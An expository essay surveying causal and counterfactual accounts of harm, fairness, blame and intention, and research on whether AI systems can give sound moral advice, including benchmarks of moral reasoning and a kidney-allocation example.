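If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, while Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

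The ten deaths in the last row come from multiplying 0.5 by 0.2, which assumes that patients who would have survived untreated are as likely as the others to be allergic to Treatment 2. The treatment would harm nobody if only patients who were going to die anyway were allergic, and it would harm 20% of patients if only those who were going to survive were allergic. A trial would find the same survival rates in each case. The zero for Treatment 1 also comes from the description of how it works, because its survival rate is the same as Treatment 2's. The doctors' preference therefore depends on information that survival rates don't provide.

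### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as expected survival and the rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning do. They call an action strictly harmful if another action is at least as good on average and causes less harm.

Their theorem is that for any factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that an agent pursuing that objective may choose a strictly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem holds when the agent has the default and at least two other actions available, and the person's well-being depends enough on the outcome that, for any two actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of the other.

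The proof constructs two environments. Each action has the same outcome probabilities in both, but action A causes more harm than action B in one environment and less in the other. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both environments, so in at least one of them it fails to rule out the more harmful action.

The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely. An agent that takes counterfactuals into account would do no better with the same data, because it needs the right causal model to know which environment it is in. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is often unavailable, and suggest assuming the greatest harm consistent with the data. This is cautious, but the greatest possible harm is 20% for both treatments, so an agent following this advice could no longer tell them apart.

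When the causal model is known, they recommend maximizing

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. They illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. Left alone, it will return $100 on average, but with large swings. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variability never makes the $10 trade, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as its own doing. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than if it had done nothing.

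They also applied the method to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but average improvement by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumption about how a patient's response at one dose relates to the same patient's condition without the drug. A trial that compares separate groups can't check this assumption.

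### A fair decision about an applicant

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), a program's decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

where Ŷ is the decision, A is a protected attribute such as race, and X is everything else the program knows about the person. The notation A ← a′ means that someone changes the attribute in the causal model and lets everything it affects change too. The facts after the bar are the same on both sides, so the formula compares one person with herself.

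Suppose that a college admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and that members of one group usually get coaching that adds 10 points:

score = ability + 10 × G

where G is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant without the coaching, whose ability is 65, scores 65, and the college rejects her. Had she belonged to the other group, she would have scored 75 and got in. The rule is unfair by this definition, even though the college never looks at G. A rule based on ability would be fair, but the college would need to know G to work out ability from the score. Deleting race from the data can therefore make fair treatment harder.

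Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on the records of 21,790 American law students by predicting their first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used race and sex, 0.894 for one that left them out, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two models designed to be counterfactually fair. The errors of the two fair models were thus up to 6% larger than that of the model that used race and sex. But the researchers assume that the grades are themselves biased, so the other models may have been more accurate partly because they reproduced that bias.

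Checking that group membership makes no difference on average would not be enough. A program could favour half the members of a group and penalize the other half, and the effects would cancel out, as they did for the treatment that reversed every patient's outcome.

A common objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex while leaving the rest of the person the same. A woman's sex may have affected her name, her schooling and how people have treated her since birth. If we imagine all of that changed, we may no longer be thinking about the same applicant, but if we change only the sex recorded on her application, we miss most of what people mean by discrimination. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

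Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters already change an employer's perception of race by varying the names on job applications. This is a good answer for discrimination by someone reading an application, but it is less helpful for effects that build up over a lifetime, because people still have to decide which of them are unfair. If women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants, a causal graph can show that this lowers their overall admission rate, but not whether the college has wronged them.

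### Causes with a backup

To assign blame, people need to know who caused an outcome, and asking what would have happened otherwise can give the wrong answer. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she didn't, so the bottle would have shattered anyway, but Suzy's throw clearly caused it to shatter.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with such cases by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the equations

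Billy throws ← not (Suzy throws)

bottle shatters ← Suzy throws or Billy throws

Now suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, but we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was an actual cause. In general, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the event would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held at their actual values. The event must also include nothing unnecessary, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" doesn't count as a cause.

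Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock is enough to shatter it. Under this method, Suzy's throw isn't a cause by itself, because the bottle would still shatter if only Billy threw. But it wouldn't shatter if neither threw, so the two throws together are the cause, and each is part of it.

### Degrees of blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make blame depend on what a person believed before acting. The degree of blameworthiness for doing a instead of a′ is

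(P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

A negative difference in probability counts as zero, and so does a negative extra cost. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses someone. If a person had several alternatives, the one that gives the highest value counts.

For example, suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and he did nothing. Acting would have reduced the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0. If Bob's death has a cost of 90, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.91 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

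The formula gives a strange result when there is a backup. If Suzy is certain that Billy would throw, her throw doesn't change the probability that the bottle will shatter, so she gets no blame. By the same reasoning, a hired killer would be blameless if his only choice was whether to shoot and he knew that a second killer would shoot if he didn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, so he could still be responsible on their account, but a blameworthiness of zero still seems wrong.

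They define intention roughly this way. A person intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. Suppose someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one man. She would have pulled the lever even if the side track had been empty, so she doesn't intend his death. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. Pulling the lever would be pointless if the trolley missed him, so she intends it to hit him. People usually judge pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop version, although one man dies and five people live in both. A system that predicted only the number of deaths could not explain this difference in judgment.

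### When the simple definition misses a harm

Backups are also a problem for the simple definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp because it failed to distinguish it from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so by the simple definition it didn't harm them.

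Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being used as the standard for the case. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause of their getting this outcome instead of a better one. If we hold fixed that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

The default utility also helps distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. By this definition, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may be disagreeing about the default.

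Richens and colleagues deal with backups by leaving out some causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, they measure the direct harm by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose which paths to leave out. In response, Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

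The two groups also disagree about the treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option. On their count, Treatment 2 harms everyone who dies after it, which is 20% of patients, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 harms patients who die after it but would have survived with Treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody.

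Richens and colleagues answer that people normally measure a medicine's harm against no treatment, and that a medicine is not harmful just because it is less effective than another. To judge a doctor who neglects a duty to treat, they would use the standard treatment as the default. Ordinary usage seems to support them, since few people would say that Treatment 1 harmed a patient it merely failed to cure.

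### Testing AI systems on causes and counterfactuals

Few tests require AI systems to apply definitions like these. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that tests of reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals are still relatively scarce, and that existing tests often score only the final answer.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduced HCR-Bench, a test of judgements about actual causes. It contains 1,093 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In one, Janet is responsible for oiling a machine but forgets. Her colleague Kate notices but does nothing, since it isn't her job, and the machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, and the correct answer is yes.

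Zhang and colleagues also built a system that helps language models with such questions. The model identifies the events and judges, for example, whether each was an actual cause by Halpern's definition, broke a norm or was intentional. Fixed rules then turn these judgements into an answer. The system consistently brought the models' answers closer to people's, but the rules do part of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the models could apply the definition on their own.

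The answers originally came from experiments on people, but GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by moving existing ones to new settings, and each new story kept the answer from the story it was based on. Agreeing with people is different from applying Halpern's definition. People are more inclined to call something a cause if it was abnormal, or if it was an action instead of a failure to act. The test also leaves out questions about intention.

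Discrimination is easier to test, at least crudely, because a researcher can change one word in a description. The earlier traffic-accident case, in which GPT-5.2 did badly, was a test of this kind. But changing a word doesn't change everything that a person's sex may have affected, so passing such a test would not establish counterfactual fairness.

### The weight of a harm

None of these definitions specifies how much weight to give a harm. Under the objective that Richens and colleagues recommend, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. The scores are equal when λ is 3, which means that one death caused by the treatment counts as much as four lives saved by it. If Treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor who gave such deaths more weight than that would leave patients untreated.

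Experts disagree about whether to give harms extra weight. According to Beckers and colleagues, the statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual practice of treating patients whenever this raises the average chance of recovery, which gives harms no extra weight (λ = 0). Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should also consider how many patients the treatment would harm and how many it would benefit, and they read "first do no harm" as a reason to weigh harms more heavily.

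Adding up harms to different people requires further choices. A policy certain to harm one particular person has the same expected total harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a policy harms some group disproportionately. Someone would have to choose the size of the penalty and list the protected groups in advance.

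## Arguments and studies on AI help with hard moral questions

Someone has to choose such weights and penalties, and some philosophers think AI could help people choose them well. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give the example of a person donating to charity. She may not know how the charity uses her money. She may favour a cause in her own country because it moves her, even though the money would do more good elsewhere. Or she may know what she ought to do and spend the money on herself anyway. An AI adviser could find the missing facts, point out the bias, and suggest ways of thinking about the question that hadn't occurred to her. Professional Go players, for example, improved after studying how AI programs play.

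Causal knowledge would clearly help with the facts, since the donor needs to know what her money would change. It is less clear whether a machine could find out what is right.

### Answers that are hard to check

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even systems that fell short would probably get closer to them than humans do.

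The main argument that AI could help with hard moral questions is an analogy with people. People know many things they can't verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but the general reasoning ability it produced also works for philosophy. AI developers could aim for philosophical skill directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress might be fast.

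A proof checker can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct, but nothing similar exists for moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways around this problem. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether the philosophers agree with it. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of a great philosopher can. In the other, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several systems that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask that system about ethics.

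Both plans could fail even if every system reasoned flawlessly. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might reason equally well, but they would still disagree. Careful reasoning makes a person's beliefs consistent, but it doesn't correct a bad starting point. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and suggests trusting answers that very different systems agree on. Their agreement would be good evidence only if the systems had not all learned the same mistakes from the same human texts.

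### Judging for oneself

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that an AI system able to do almost any task can be good only if it makes its own moral judgements. He starts with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A machine with any fixed goal might achieve it just as disastrously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and start out uncertain what those preferences are. Sparks objects that people sometimes prefer terrible things. In some periods, most people preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and he thinks such preferences should count for nothing.

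Sparks makes a similar objection to training a machine to predict people's moral verdicts, because this would preserve the errors of one time and place. In his view, someone who makes a moral judgement can step back from any goal and ask whether pursuing it would be good. An ordinary reinforcement learning system can't do this, because its whole aim is to maximize a reward that someone else specified. He doesn't think a machine that could do this is impossible, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to build one.

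His argument applies more to machines that act than to machines that advise, because the person taking the advice can ask whether the goal is good. The argument also raises the worry that a machine acting on its own moral judgements might judge badly.

### A system that predicts without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating understanding from action. Its "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. Developers would train it to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories about how the world works, and another would use them to answer questions.

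One such question is whether an act would cause harm. The system would consider every plausible theory, not just the likeliest one:

P(harm | act) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | act, theory)

In an invented example, a hospital's AI agent wants to change a drug dose. Under a theory with a probability of 0.9, the risk of harm is 1%, and under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1, it is 40%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or about 5%. If the hospital's limit is 2%, the system blocks the change, although it would have allowed it based on the more probable theory alone.

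This is probably the most direct use of machine understanding in ethics, because the estimate is only as good as the theories behind it. Those theories also have to be causal to predict the effect of a new act. But people would still have to set the limit and define harm, which is difficult if harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. An act can also be wrong without harming anyone, as when someone breaks a promise and the other person never finds out.

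### Taking a machine's word for it

Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odder to take her word that eating them is wrong and think no more about it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons. She argues that such testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually can't give them moral understanding, which requires abilities such as explaining a verdict in one's own words and applying the reason for it to a similar case. People have to develop these abilities through practice.

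Hills gives two reasons why moral understanding matters. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can judge new cases correctly, and can also do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but not for those reasons.

The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who opposes sexism but often can't recognize it, even when the women he knows point it out. Jones thinks he should believe them. Hills largely accepts this, since people with poor judgement may do better to follow a reliable adviser, even if a fully virtuous person would rarely need to. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects to Hills's account of moral understanding. She argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand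 experience matters so much to it. If experience does matter in this way, machines without it would have a disadvantage that more training text might not remove.

Hills's argument does not apply to advice whose reasons a person examines and accepts or rejects. Language models usually give reasons, so the danger lies mainly in how people use them. Landes and colleagues make the same point with an example of two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. Landes and colleagues want AI advisers to help people see reasons for themselves, for example by asking a diner why she might choose the vegan pizza over the steak.

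A prompt of this kind can work even if its source knows nothing. For example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her papers, and one day the joke makes her notice a real mistake. A machine with no moral understanding could therefore help a person acquire some. Sonja can't recheck her work after every joke, but a question from a colleague who knows statistics is worth taking seriously. Understanding would make an AI adviser more useful because more of its questions would be worth answering.

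*How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral theory is true, from weak moral experts, who know what follows from each plausible theory. People can use weak experts' knowledge without taking anyone's word about right and wrong. Mintz-Woo is writing about philosophers, but this more modest expertise might also suit machines. Suppose someone believes that a kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life, and also that a patient's age should make no difference. An AI adviser could point out that these beliefs often conflict, because younger patients usually gain more years. The person can check this herself and then decide which belief to give up.

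### Losing the skill

Landes and colleagues discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's fear that people who let machines solve their moral problems will lose the ability to solve them, just as people who rely constantly on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. Someone who had only followed an AI adviser's instructions would be no better at making moral decisions if the adviser stopped working.

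Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, reply that the danger of losing moral skill is overblown and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes outweighs it. They give no evidence about how much skill people would lose, and the comparison with navigation doesn't show this either. Landes and colleagues offer a more practical reply: design advisers that make people do the thinking. But many users would rather have the answer. Landes and colleagues criticize even advisers that work from the user's own values, because people who have entered their values once may feel that their moral work is done.

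### Whose dilemma it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, follows it and sleeps well. Another man, Brian, uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Sparrow thinks it is sensible for Brian to rely on an app but foolish for Adam to do so.

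According to Sparrow, the difference is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone competent can calculate Brian's interest for him, but nobody can take over Adam's decision, and any remorse will be about what Adam did. Moral advice also gets much of its weight from the life of the person giving it. Advice from someone who once had to make the same decision about her own father can help Adam see what is at stake, while the same words on a tea towel would be banal. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks its moral advice can be worth no more than a book's.

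Adam's main mistake, however, is to obey without thinking, and he would be just as foolish to obey a panel of real experts. Sparrow accepts that facts such as his father's likely quality of life can help Adam, and that a moral theory may help him no matter who explains it. Sparrow's argument is convincing against a machine that decides for Adam, but it doesn't rule out one that helps him think. Books have also changed many people's moral views. Sparrow also claims that moral advice without a life behind it is often "mere words", but this is partly a prediction about how people will respond to such advice.

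### Advice that people rate as wise

So far, people who judge moral advice without knowing its source have rated AI advice highly. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without identifying the source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better in almost every respect.

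These ratings show that people find the advice impressive, but they don't show that it is right or that anyone acted better after reading it. People may rate clear, confident prose highly whatever the quality of the reasoning.

### Agreement with people's verdicts

Most researchers have measured how often a model agrees with people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, often from people recruited online.

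Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting moral verdicts is different from reasoning well. They compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They also mention models that outscored people on ethics tests but changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a question without changing its moral content.

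The people whose judgments a system learns from may also disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses an early example, MedEthEx, a program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on imagined cases. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what the ethicist who trained it would say.

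### Finding the facts that matter

Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all the tests they surveyed used stories in which almost every detail was morally important. A real adviser has to find the important details first. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this ability in two experiments.

The first experiment used 12 published stories. Six models and people without philosophical training listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and said what other information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from models. The second experiment used 586 new judges and 12 new stories, with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed. It also included answers from professional philosophers.

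For each model, the researchers estimated a number, β, that gives the chance of a judge preferring its answer to the untrained person's:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's β for finding the relevant features in the published stories was 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. The table converts the other figures in the same way. A dash means the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

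| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model beat the untrained people at this task in the second experiment, and three did worse. The irrelevant details may not fully explain this, because the stories were also new to the models, and the judges and the people writing answers were different. The researchers had also picked the best human answer to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. The philosophers did no better than the untrained people on any question. Philosophical training may not help with such cases, or ordinary judges may not be able to tell when it has.

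*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The study used 1,000 stories and no human judges. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a story, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or someone else's chat history. A separate program turned each feature into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two sets of features were.

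On this measure, identical meanings score 1. The models averaged 0.80 to 0.86, while their answers to unrelated stories scored 0.57 to 0.69. The additions often changed the number of features a model listed but apparently not their subject matter. In several conditions, a much weaker model scored near the level for unrelated stories, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

A model with a high score might still miss an important feature, because the program finds the best match for each feature and averages the match scores. If four of five features match perfectly and the fifth has a best match of 0.6, the average is 0.92, even if the fifth should have decided the case. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same vague list every time would get a perfect score.

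### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades how models reason about moral dilemmas. In one of its 1,000 scenarios, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, at least 20 for each scenario, and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A model gains points for things like identifying an important consideration and loses them for faults such as giving harmful advice.

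To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, which gives the criteria an advantage over tests that reward agreement. Chiu and colleagues found that a model's size and its results in mathematics, coding and science didn't predict how well it reasoned about morality. The models also favoured some moral theories, especially those of Kant and the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham.

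MoReBench's main scores are for the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which may not be what produced the answer. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of that reasoning. Another AI model did the grading, and its decisions matched those of human experts well but not perfectly. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can write a good moral argument than that it relies on one to reach its answer.

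### From rules to reasons

The companies that build these models have begun to train them on reasons as well as rules. Anthropic announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that it had replaced Claude's old constitution, a list of separate principles, with one that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model trained on rigid rules may learn the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the user's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The company kept firm rules for a few cases where mistakes could be disastrous.

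OpenAI made a similar change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and organized the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it did this because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

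Both companies limit what they leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, and Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views for now, because Claude may be mistaken or may have picked up bad values in training. These limits are sensible as long as nobody can tell whether a model understands the reasons or has only learned to repeat them.

### Testing whether a model grasps a reason

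Suppose a model tells someone to keep a promise to visit a sick friend because the friend is counting on it. Researchers could change the story so that the friend has asked for no visitors. A model that understands the reason should then change its advice or find a different reason. Changing the weather or the friend's name should make no difference. Researchers could also describe a case with no promise, such as a colleague who has arranged her shift around a lift to work, and see whether the model notices that she is counting on someone too.

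Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues tested only whether models ignore irrelevant changes to a story. A vague answer that fits every story would pass that test, but it would fail if the researchers also changed something relevant. Using both kinds of change would test most of what Hills means by moral understanding.

A model might still pass for a reason other than the one it gives. Researchers could test this by suppressing its representation of the friend's reliance, as others did with preeclampsia, and seeing whether the advice changes. In the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, nobody had checked whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdicts.

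These tests would show whether users can rely on the model's reasons in cases its developers didn't foresee. They would not persuade Sparrow, who would say that a model with no life of its own can't face a dilemma, however well it handles reasons.

### Who gets the kidney

A surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their records, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

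Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to train an AI system on the surgeon's choices between patients in hundreds of imagined pairs, and then correct its predictions for his ignorance, confusion and bias. It would predict what he would decide if he were rested and well informed. If the prediction differed from his choice that night, he would have a reason to think again, but he would still make the decision.

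Their team surveyed the public to find out which features should count. In early results, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter, and the vast majority said that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and about whether patients with children should have priority.

The system would only need to predict the surgeon's judgements, not understand them. A system with causal knowledge could do more, but some questions would remain.

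| Consideration | What causal knowledge could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | How long patients like these live with and without a transplant | Whether to favour the patient who gains most or the one who is worst off |
| Waiting time | Whether a patient joined the list late because of poor medical care | How much waiting should count |
| Drinking | How likely it is that alcohol caused the disease | Whether patients should lose priority for causing their own illness |
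| Children | How a parent's death would probably affect them | Whether parents should come before people without children |
| Race | Whether a rule that uses postal codes puts one group at a disadvantage | Which disadvantages are unfair |

Suppose that Anna would gain 15 years of life from the kidney and has waited one year, while Ben would gain 10 years and has waited five. If w is the value of a year's wait, measured in years of life gained, their scores are

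Anna: 15 + w,  Ben: 10 + 5w

The scores are equal when w, the weight given to waiting, is 1.25. Anna should get the kidney if w is lower and Ben should get it if w is higher, but knowledge of kidneys can't determine w.

Better causal knowledge can sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant. If new tests show that Anna's body would probably reject this kidney, and she can expect to gain only 8 years, Ben has the stronger claim whatever weight people give to waiting. An adviser that understood kidney disease could therefore resolve some moral disputes without taking a side on the moral question.

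Real considerations can't simply be added up, because the weight of one can depend on another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if he has a conviction for child abuse. Machine learning could capture some of these interactions in people's judgements, but it would not show whether the judgements were right.

Pope Leo XIV doubts that a lack of moral knowledge is the main problem. He said that many ethical principles for AI are already known, but institutions are needed to put them into practice, and that decisions about life must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). The kidney case partly fits this view, since nearly everyone already agrees that race shouldn't matter, and a hospital needs someone to check that its rules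 respect this.

People also agree that need and benefit both matter, but the surgeon can't choose between Ben and Anna on that basis alone when Ben's need is greater and Anna would benefit more. An AI system could show a transplant authority how many years of life each weighting of need against benefit would save and which patients would lose out. The authority would still have to choose a weighting and justify it to those patients.
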